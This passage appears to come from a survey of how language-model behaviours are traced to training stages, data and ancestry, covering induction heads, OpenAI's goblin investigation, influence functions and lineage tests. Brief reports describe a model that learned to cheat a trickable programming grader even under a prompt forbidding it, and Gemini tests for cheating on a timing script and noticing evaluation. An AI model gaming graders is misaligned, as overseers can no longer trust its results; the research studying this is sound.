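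The predictions that changed also fit the explanation. Between the start and end of the window, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening paragraph of Harry Potter. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A copying mechanism would produce that error, but general improvement would not. This is only one passage, but it is more specific evidence than a match in timing.

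The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate, and some small models went through the same transition on a different dataset. Apart from those, however, all 34 models in the study saw the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 34 independent observations. The study also included only one run of each model and few checkpoints of the large ones. The most serious alternative explanation is a shared cause. During the window, the models may have learned to combine heads in different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

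### Making induction heads easier to form

To go beyond timing, the team changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current token, the query, with one from each earlier token, the key. The "smeared key" design lets head $h$ mix the key of token $j$ with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

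Training adjusts $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is near 0, the key of "sat" is mostly the key of "cat". The second "cat" can then match that key without a previous-token head.

With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquired. In models with two or more layers, the jump came earlier. The timing therefore depends on how easily the circuit can form. The one-layer result is also evidence against the shared cause as a full explanation, because a one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers.

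The experiment doesn't show how much induction heads contribute in an ordinary deep model. Smeared keys help any computation that uses the previous token, and Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain. In bigger models, heads that combine information in other ways might form in the same period of training and together contribute more than induction heads do.

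Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads at successive checkpoints. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing one of the other heads usually improved the in-context learning score. They explain that this damages ordinary prediction, leaving more tokens that the model can predict only from earlier text. The gap between the losses at tokens 50 and 500 therefore widens even though the model has got worse. The score can be misleading when an intervention affects the two losses differently.

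Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, because testing every head in a model with 1,000 times as many weights takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Their argument for large models relies on timing, similarity to small models and some examples of individual heads. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that met the strict copying definition also matched words across English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one. They rate the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones.

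### Gradual parts behind a sharp change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in a two-layer model trained on an artificial task. Each prompt contained two labelled handwritten characters, then one of them again, and the model had to give the repeated character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random in each prompt, so memorising them didn't help. For a while the model split its predictions between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

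When the team removed single heads from the finished model, only the loss of the strongest induction head had a visible effect, of a percentage point or two. They then switched off every head in the second layer except one. The strongest head alone achieved about 98% accuracy, and the other heads did equally well without it. An investigator who only removed heads one at a time would have concluded that most of them had no part in the task.

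The researchers also trained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. The model learned the task whichever head they chose, but the jump came later, so the extra heads made the ability appear sooner but weren't necessary for it. How a head developed alone did not fully predict its role alongside the others. For example, the second-strongest head in the full model was among the slowest to learn by itself.

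To find out what the jump depends on, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. At each training step, they replace chosen activations with values they have set, and the rest of the model trains with those values in place. This lets them supply one working part of a circuit from the start and see whether the rest of the circuit develops faster. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the jump. One copies the label to the output, a step that many researchers had assumed was easy to learn.

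Parts that each improve smoothly could still produce a jump in ability, because their success rates multiply, as they do in exact-match scoring. If a model succeeds only when three independent parts all work, raising each part's reliability from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.9 raises the model's success rate from 3% to 22% and then to 73%. No single part changes abruptly when the ability does, so searching for one that did would be a mistake. It is unclear whether the same parts limit when induction appears in large models, which learn it alongside many other skills.

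An earlier stage can also delay a later one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learn to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They first give all symbols equal probability, then predict each symbol according to how often it has occurred in the prompt, and then switch rapidly to the correct rule, which is based on pairs of symbols. The study found evidence that the simpler solution based on single symbols delays the correct one. If one stage always comes before another, it may be helping the later stage, hindering it or doing neither.

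### Mechanisms that change after the transition

A correct explanation of how an ability began may not explain how the finished model does the same thing. Barez and colleagues describe two examples. In 2023, Singh and co-workers found that models trained on artificial data can develop in-context learning, then switch to using answers stored in their weights while the training loss is still falling. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt reported that induction heads can turn into "function vector heads", which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. These heads come to dominate few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples.

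Olsson's team partly anticipated this. A steady score of 0.4 does not prove that the mechanism stays the same, because predictions at token 50 keep improving, and improving on them by a further 0.4 may require additional mechanisms. The team considered its argument stronger for the transition than for the end of training.

The two groups also measured different things. Olsson's score averages over ordinary text, while few-shot learning concerns particular tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore doesn't rule out that induction heads started the general improvement. If some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, the training history also explains where those function vector heads came from, which an analysis of the finished model would not.

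### Suppressing syntactic attention

The most thorough test of suppression is a study of grammatical attention that Saphra, one of its authors, uses as her test case. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-type models, in which some attention heads come to link words according to grammar. To fill in "nests" in a phrase like "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". To measure this structure, the researchers took the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counted how often the word it attended to most was the grammatically correct one. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would score 0.50.

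The abrupt rise in structure around step 20,000 and the jump in grammar that followed it appeared in all three ordinary runs, and both were still sharp when the team used continuous scores. To intervene, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head gives between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

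| Training | Loss | Language-understanding tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Models trained with the structure suppressed throughout had no clear jump in grammatical ability and finished with a lower score. They still had about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, so they must have learned much of the grammar in another way. The paper's claim that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore too strong. The paper does acknowledge that models eventually develop alternatives for some of these abilities.

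Promoting the structure made it form earlier, and the jump in grammar still came after it. This is good evidence that the two are connected, because a shared cause at a fixed point in training would not move with the structure. But the final grammar score was no higher than normal, and the loss was much worse. Models seem to need a certain amount of this structure, and more does not improve their grammar. That could explain why the structure and grammatical ability were not correlated across 25 finished models, which may all have had enough of it.

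As a side effect, the suppressed models also made a separate early improvement at about step 6,000, apparently by relying more on distant words. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may have discouraged attention to nearby words in general. A useful control would penalise attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words. The authors accept that the cause may be something strongly associated with the structure rather than the structure itself.

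The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. Removing the penalty at step 3,000 made the structure form sooner and more strongly than usual. At step 100,000 these models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden rise in structure never happened. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was developing. The structure would therefore have looked harmful in an experiment that suppressed it only at the start, but useful in one that suppressed it throughout.

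Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding that image classifiers briefly need category-selective neurons near the start of training.

Forked runs can show when an intervention matters. Researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor, and repeat this from other checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, Frankle and co-workers did this by changing only the random noise in training. Continuations from an early checkpoint could end at solutions separated by a barrier of high loss, while those from later checkpoints usually ended at solutions joined by a straight path of low loss. Because small disturbances early in training can change which solution a model reaches, tests of early interventions need several seeds and undisturbed continuations for comparison.

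### Removing word-sense heads at every checkpoint

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested the attention heads that help Pythia models distinguish "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb". After training, the representations of the model with 14 million weights explained 15% of the variation in human judgements, and those of the model with 410 million explained 52%.

At about the time the score rose, two of the four heads in the third layer of the smaller model began attending from the noun to the word that indicated its meaning. Trott notes that this timing does not show that the heads helped distinguish the noun's senses. The researchers therefore disabled the two heads at each checkpoint, either by setting the weights that direct their attention to zero or by resetting those weights to their values at step 1. As a control, they did the same to the other two heads in the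 layer.

Disabling the target heads lowered the model's score more than disabling the control heads did. As a share of the intact model's score, the gap was 21 percentage points when the heads were zeroed and 33 when they were reset to step 1. The gap first appeared at about step 1,000, when the ability did. One target head mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Removing the heads only from the finished model would have understated the first head's role.

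"Word-sense head" may still be the wrong name for these heads. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "kind of" before the noun, one of the two heads mainly attended to the last inserted word, as a simple previous-token head would. The other still attended to the informative word, but neither head reliably attended to informative verbs. The researchers also did not test whether the heads behave the same way with unambiguous words, as in "marinated pork". The rest of the model had developed alongside these heads, so disabling them at a checkpoint cannot show that the ability would not have developed without them. Blocking them from the start of training would test that.

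In the larger model, Rivière and Trott chose six heads whose attention was much less affected by such changes in wording. These were better candidates for a general role in distinguishing meanings, yet disabling them had an average effect across layers of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no effect in the best-performing layer. This model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, so other heads may perform the same function. Singh's experiment suggests how to check this, by switching off whole groups of heads and then restoring them one at a time. Without that check, removal at each checkpoint is least reliable in large models, where the cost of retraining makes the other tests hardest.

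## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage and its data

To explain a habit such as mentioning goblins, an investigator usually starts with the stages of training, because suppressing a component during training requires knowing which component to suppress. The procedure is to measure the behaviour after every stage, rerun the stage where it changed, altering one ingredient, and then search that stage's data or rewards for what produced the behaviour. In practice, companies often search first and rerun last, if at all, because searching takes far less compute.

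### Measuring after every stage

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) took the first step with twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. It measured how often each one gave unsafe answers on two safety tests. Some of its results, for the branch that answers directly (Instruct) and the branch that reasons first (Think), were:

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
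|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came with SFT. Preference tuning then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and on SORRY-Bench reinforcement learning lowered it again. An investigator with only the SFT and final checkpoints would see the Instruct model's rate on that test rise from 3.0% to 3.9%, but would not know that it had been higher in between. The two branches differed in their training data as well as their objectives, and the paper warns against concluding from the table that learning to reason makes a model less safe.

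Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that researchers therefore cannot separate a stage's own effect from inherited effects by studying a single sequence of stages. They trained models on survey questions that two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied the share of answers from each group and compared five combinations of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

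One experiment began with eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from almost complete agreement with one party to almost complete agreement with the other. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of answers made every version neutral, but preference tuning on an even mixture left each version close to where it had started. The last stage therefore has no fixed contribution, because the same data had a large effect or almost none depending on the method and on what came before.

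To trace a behaviour to one training stage, researchers can vary that stage and hold everything else constant. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of a small model on different data at the end of pretraining, then gave them all identical SFT and preference tuning. The copy trained on safety data was slightly less capable afterwards, and the paper could attribute this gap to pretraining because post-training was the same for every copy. Researchers have used similar comparisons to trace some biases to pretraining.

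### When a stage reveals what was already there

A behaviour that first appears after SFT may have existed in some form before it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model recalls information from earlier in its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, compared with 58 after SFT. Later training stages barely changed this. The outputs alone suggest that the model learned to recall this information during SFT.

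The paper also reports results from a probe, a small classifier trained to read the information directly from the model's activations. The probe was right 79% of the time on the base model, so much of the information was present even when the model failed to use it. After SFT the probe was right 95% of the time, so SFT may have improved the representation as well as the model's use of it. The paper concludes that the comparison does not establish which stage formed the representation.

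The reverse can also happen. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, an Olmo 3 model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no trend. Reinforcement learning may have made the model worse at using information it still represented.

One way to test whether a training stage created a behaviour or only revealed it is to try to elicit the behaviour from the checkpoint before that stage, using better prompts or a little training. The random-reward experiments on OLMo 2 did this for arithmetic. Another way is to skip the earlier stages. Ai2 released six versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares them with the ordinary Instruct and Think models. If a behaviour also appears in these six versions, SFT was not necessary for it.

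The same study controls for the effect of written reasoning. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could change their answers even if training had changed nothing else in the weights. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer at once. Any remaining difference from the base model is due to the weights.

### The goblin investigation, step by step

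OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins is the best-known attempt to trace a habit in a commercial model. After complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but without a starting rate, this figure does not show how common the word was. An increase from 4 mentions per million responses to 11 would also be a 175% rise.

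The second clue was that the goblin mentions clustered in the Nerdy personality. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, the Nerdy prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might have caused this clustering without any special training.

OpenAI linked the Nerdy reward to the goblins by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. Because the task was the same, the result can't be explained by some tasks both inviting goblins and earning high rewards. But the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. Someone could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in each response and scoring it again. Either way, training on these rewards would make the word more common, because reinforcement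 learning raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring response. OpenAI's figure of 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the responses with creature words scored.

OpenAI also found that mentions of creatures rose in parallel during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rise with the prompt is good evidence that training was responsible, because the prompt stayed the same throughout. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present, and infers that the habit then spread to responses without it. But the two rates would also have risen together if another reward or dataset in the same run had encouraged mentions of creatures regardless of the prompt.

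The last step was to explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found mentions of goblins and gremlins in its SFT data, along with a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Earlier models' rollouts could have carried the habit into this data, but OpenAI does not say how many of the examples came from rollouts, or what happened when it trained without them. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may have contributed.

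OpenAI reports no controlled run without the Nerdy reward. Its fix removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be unclear which change was responsible. Separating the two effects would take four runs, one for each combination of reward or no reward and filter or no filter, which could be short and start from a shared checkpoint.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on the spread of the habit, using small open models and SFT in place of reinforcement learning. They collected responses that all mentioned goblins and fine-tuned models on them under various system prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then counted goblins under that prompt and under others. The averages for three training prompts were:

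| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

For the model trained only without a system prompt, the first column shows how often it mentioned goblins under the persona prompts used in the other two rows.

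Persona training alone had little effect on responses under other prompts. Once the model had learned the habit without a persona, however, persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This suggests that OpenAI's account could be right if GPT-5.1, which already mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, sometimes did so in its ordinary responses. Later rewards under the Nerdy prompt might then have spread the habit more easily. The result also means that the transfer OpenAI describes is not automatic and needs its own evidence.

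Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a different behaviour. They rewarded a model for solving programming problems under one system prompt, using a grader it could trick. After training, it cheated on about 50% of problems under that prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. So behaviour learned by reinforcement learning under one prompt can spread to others, even if the model wasn't trained in that behaviour earlier. OpenAI's conclusion that the reward increased mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt is very likely correct. Its explanation of how they spread to other prompts is plausible but much less certain.

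### How much of Gemini's safety comes from SFT

Google DeepMind has reported the kind of rerun missing from the goblin case, though it tested whole training stages rather than a single reward. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining, using Gemini's own data mixture. The researchers compared these with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

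The tests measured what the models chose in ethical dilemmas, whether they realised they were being tested, and how often they refused harmless requests, gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, or tried to cheat on a programming task by getting round a timing script. The researchers also ran the SFT-only and released models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used automated raters to look for unwanted behaviour. They describe the two models' scores, shown with 95% confidence intervals, as "remarkably similar across evals". They had expected reinforcement learning to matter more, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

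This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a series of released checkpoints. It shows that the later stages were not necessary for these scores, but one reader of the update pointed out that finding how much pretraining and SFT each contributed would require testing the pretrained models too. Another reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning might be bad at improving safety, in which case another company's might do more. Google DeepMind says that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

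The researchers also warn that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives, which could make the models look more alike than they are. For example, suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of responses and the other in 2%, or twice as often. If the raters wrongly flag another 10% of each model's responses, the measured rates become about 11% and 12%.

Experiments on small open models give a similar result and a possible reason for it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints throughout post-training and asked the models for their views on subjects such as immigration. SFT changed the answers quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of training. When the same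 model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, its share of neutral answers rose by 1 point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

Preference tuning with a standard dataset changed these views much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse responses in such datasets usually express nearly the same values, so a model can learn little about values by comparing them. When the researchers made pairs whose values clearly differed, preference tuning did change the models' views, so the small effect was due largely to the data. Gemini's reinforcement learning may likewise have changed little because its rewards rarely distinguished between safer and less safe behaviour.

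The explanation "SFT, not reinforcement learning" also covers only the last model in a lineage. A model's SFT data often contains responses written by earlier models, which may have learned a trait through reinforcement learning. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from the same Google DeepMind team, notes that a behaviour becomes easier to pass on once a teacher model has it. Reinforcement learning could therefore be the original source of a behaviour that the current model got from SFT.

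### Searching the data

Once a stage is suspected of causing a behaviour, the simplest search is for training text that matches the model's response. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, takes a response from an Olmo model and finds the longest passages in it that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most unusual passages and shows the documents they occur in. Barez and colleagues call this verbatim attribution. The matches can suggest that the model memorised a sentence, or point to a possible source of an odd claim, but they cannot show that the model would have answered differently without those documents. The method also misses training text that taught the same thing in other words, and it requires access to the training data.

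Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search by meaning instead. They studied Tülu 3, an assistant that Ai2 made from Llama 3.1 and whose post-training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Their tool, TURF, first has a language model list ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a faulty response, TURF finds the 1,000 response features in the training data most similar to the fault and counts how often each kind of prompt came with them.

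For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 training examples had prompts in formal, elaborate language. This count would mean little if most of Tülu 3's training prompts were formal, but a word count also links formal language to code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single programming dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate the word with requests for code.

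A search based on the model itself would not need anyone to describe the fault in words. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $f$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "goblin" in some context, and $\ell(z,\theta)$ the loss on a training example $z$. The influence of $z$ on the behaviour is

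$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weight change larger in directions where this constraint is weak. The first factor converts the weight change into a change in behaviour. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ should change $f$ by about $-I(z)/n$.

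Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the loss on an example with value $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, and the training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is the average, 3. Here $H$ is 1, and if the behaviour is the value of the weight, the influence of the last example is $-(3-6) = 3$. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by 1, to 2. The weight actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The prediction is poor because the removed example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be off by 0.1%.

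The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that $H$ has an inverse there, and neither assumption holds for a large network. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would also have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore use simplified versions of $H$, which add further error to a formula that is already approximate. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test an example.

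### Retraining in general, or this run in particular

Biderman and colleagues complain that papers on data attribution often confuse the question about retraining on reshuffled data with the question about one particular run. The one-weight model shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose it sees 100 examples once each, and each update moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current example:

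$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,z_t$$

An example followed by $k$ others contributes $0.1 \times 0.9^k$ of its value to the final weight. It contributes 10% if it comes last, 1.2% if twenty others follow it, and about 0.0003% if it comes first. Averaged over all possible orders, it contributes 1%. That average is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the example in the recipe, but 10% is the right figure for explaining a finished model in which the example came last.

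Large models do not forget in such a regular pattern, but the order of training examples still matters. Some methods estimate an example's average effect by training many models on different subsets of the data. TracIn instead uses checkpoints from the actual run and adds up how far a training step on the example would have changed the behaviour at each one. This comes closer to measuring the example's effect in that run, but it ignores how later training weakens or strengthens each change. In the one-weight model, it would leave out the factor $0.9^k$, which causes almost all the difference between training on the example first and training on it last.

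### Checking the answer by retraining

A direct check is to change the suspected data and train again. Murray and colleagues did this for another of Tülu 3's faults. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replies that Franklin did not invent it. Its training data includes about 250 questions that assume a false invention, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the correct response to each is to deny the premise. The model had evidently learned to deny the premise of any question in this form.

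The team trained new models with different numbers of these examples, and models trained on fewer of them denied fewer true facts. Adding questions about real inventions, with correct answers, also reduced the denials. The examples came from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, and models trained without the whole dataset also denied true facts less often. The fault therefore had a specific source in these examples and a more general one in the dataset. The new models went through SFT but not the full reinforcement learning stage, which the team says can strengthen or weaken such faults.

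Removing the data that caused a behaviour doesn't always remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's responses to 10,000 prompts, and it developed a tendency to express doubt that the year was 2026. Removing the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date had almost no effect. Replacing the responses to those prompts with a different model's did remove the tendency, so they mattered, but the rest of the data was enough to produce it without them. When many parts of the data can each cause a behaviour, removing any one of them has little effect, and a method that estimates the effect of removal will give them all a score near zero.

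The remedy is to remove a whole category of data, as *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and co-workers, did for pretraining. According to Barez and colleagues, it filtered out text related to dangerous biological knowledge and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did not acquire the knowledge, and people had difficulty bringing it out later by fine-tuning. Trying to remove knowledge after pretraining may only suppress it, and further training can bring it back.

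The result supports the claim that this knowledge comes from pretraining, because later training could not easily supply what the filtered models lacked. It also shows why it matters whether a training stage creates a behaviour or reveals it. Fine-tuning that brings out dangerous knowledge in an ordinary model has much less effect on a model that never had the knowledge, so someone who studied only the ordinary model could mistake the fine-tuning data for the source. The experiment identifies only a category of text, not the specific documents that mattered.

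Filtering can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made models more likely to memorise the information that remained. An investigator should therefore measure behaviours the filter didn't target, and compare the filtered model with one trained after removing the same amount of unrelated text.

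Researchers can test whether particular data is enough to produce a behaviour by adding it to a model's training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which found that training on artificial documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. The study followed Olmo 3's post-training recipe but left out reinforcement learning, so it shows that pretraining text can cause the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would survive all of a released model's training stages.

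## Establishing which models descend from which

When two models share a behaviour, one may have inherited it from the other, or they may have learned it separately from the same web pages or copied it from a third model. A claim of inheritance therefore needs evidence of descent other than the shared behaviour.

A model's documentation is the obvious place to look for its parent. On Hugging Face, this is the model card, which describes the model and can name the one it came from. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that developers fill in this information voluntarily and that there is no mechanism to check it. It can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, for example when someone re-uploads another person's model. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the platform's models had a card.

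### Descent through weights, text and merging

A model can descend from another through weights even if it inherits only some of them. Meta built the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 from selected parts of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. A model can also have two parents, one through weights and the other through distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of a Qwen mathematics model and then trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

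Without merging, each model has at most one parent by weights, so a family forms a tree. Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more parents, which joins branches and turns the tree into a network.

The choice of method depends mainly on what the investigator can get hold of:

| Available evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Weights of both models | whether they share a starting point |
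| Weights of both, plus the supposed parent's starting weights and test data | whether the claim that one is the other's parent is plausible |
| The probabilities each model gives to chosen text | a family tree with directions, if the training tasks are known |
| Text written by each model | groups of similar models, or the likely teacher of a distilled one |

### Testing for a shared starting point

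*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) counts two models as independent if they started from different random weights. A distilled student is independent of its teacher by this definition, so a test that finds no dependence does not rule out distillation.

One test of whether a model descends from another relies on the hidden units in a layer having no natural order, since swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. With random starting weights, a unit that comes to respond to dates, for example, is equally likely to end up in any position. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them, so a descendant keeps its ancestor's order, while an independently trained model has an unrelated one.

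The researchers pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. If unit $i$ pairs with unit $\pi(i)$, the agreement in order among $h$ units is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The statistic $r$ is 1 when every unit has the same position as its partner, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. With ten units, independent models would match perfectly about once in 3.6 million comparisons. The researchers convert $r$ into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between independent models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

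They tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values of practically zero. One of the descendants, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, to Llama 2. Comparing outputs would have been misleading, because CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of two independently trained models differed from each other.

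To check that shared data does not cause false positives, Zhu's team trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data orders. Across four checkpoints and four versions of the test, the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

Someone can hide a model's origin from the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second version. In these models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate sets of weights, and shuffling one set without the other would break the model. The second version matches the hidden units of two models twice, once by each number, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results are not guaranteed to be true p-values, but they behaved like them on the 141 pairs of unrelated models. For related models they stayed near zero,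 even when the researchers retrained a single layer from scratch. This version also works layer by layer on models of different sizes, which is how the team identified the layers of Llama 3.1 that Meta reused.

### Parent or sibling

Two fine-tuned copies of one base model share a starting point just as a parent and child do, so a positive result does not show which model came first, or whether either descends from the other. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test a specific claim that model $P$ is the parent of model $C$. They construct a third model from the difference between the two:

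$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights from which the parent's training began. If $C$ came from $P$, the third model should contain the part of the parent's knowledge that fine-tuning changed or removed. The researchers run all three models on probe data, turn the responses into vectors, and check whether the sum of the child's vector and the third model's vector is close to the parent's.

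The weights of any two models of the same shape add up in this way, whether or not the models are related, so the only evidence of descent is whether their behaviour adds up too. The paper presents additive behaviour as a necessary condition for descent, so failing the test counts against a claimed parent more than passing it counts in favour. A false claim is hardest to detect when it names a grandparent as the parent, because a grandparent will also be similar to the child. The method also needs the starting weights and suitable probe data, which an outsider would usually have to get from the parent's owner.

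### From distances to a tree

With more than two models, an investigator can measure the distance between every pair and look for a tree that fits. Suppose the squared distances between the weights of four models are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 11 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

If each round of training moves the weights at right angles to the others, which is a reasonable approximation for unrelated changes to billions of weights, squared distances add up along the branches of the tree. There are three ways to divide the models into pairs:

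- AB and CD: 5 + 6 = 11
- AC and BD: 9 + 12 = 21
- AD and BC: 11 + 10 = 21

The lowest total gives the correct pairs, so A belongs with B and C with D. The other totals are equal because both include the middle branch twice, and that branch has length (21 − 11)/2 = 5. The branches leading to A, B, C and D have lengths 2, 3, 2 and 4.

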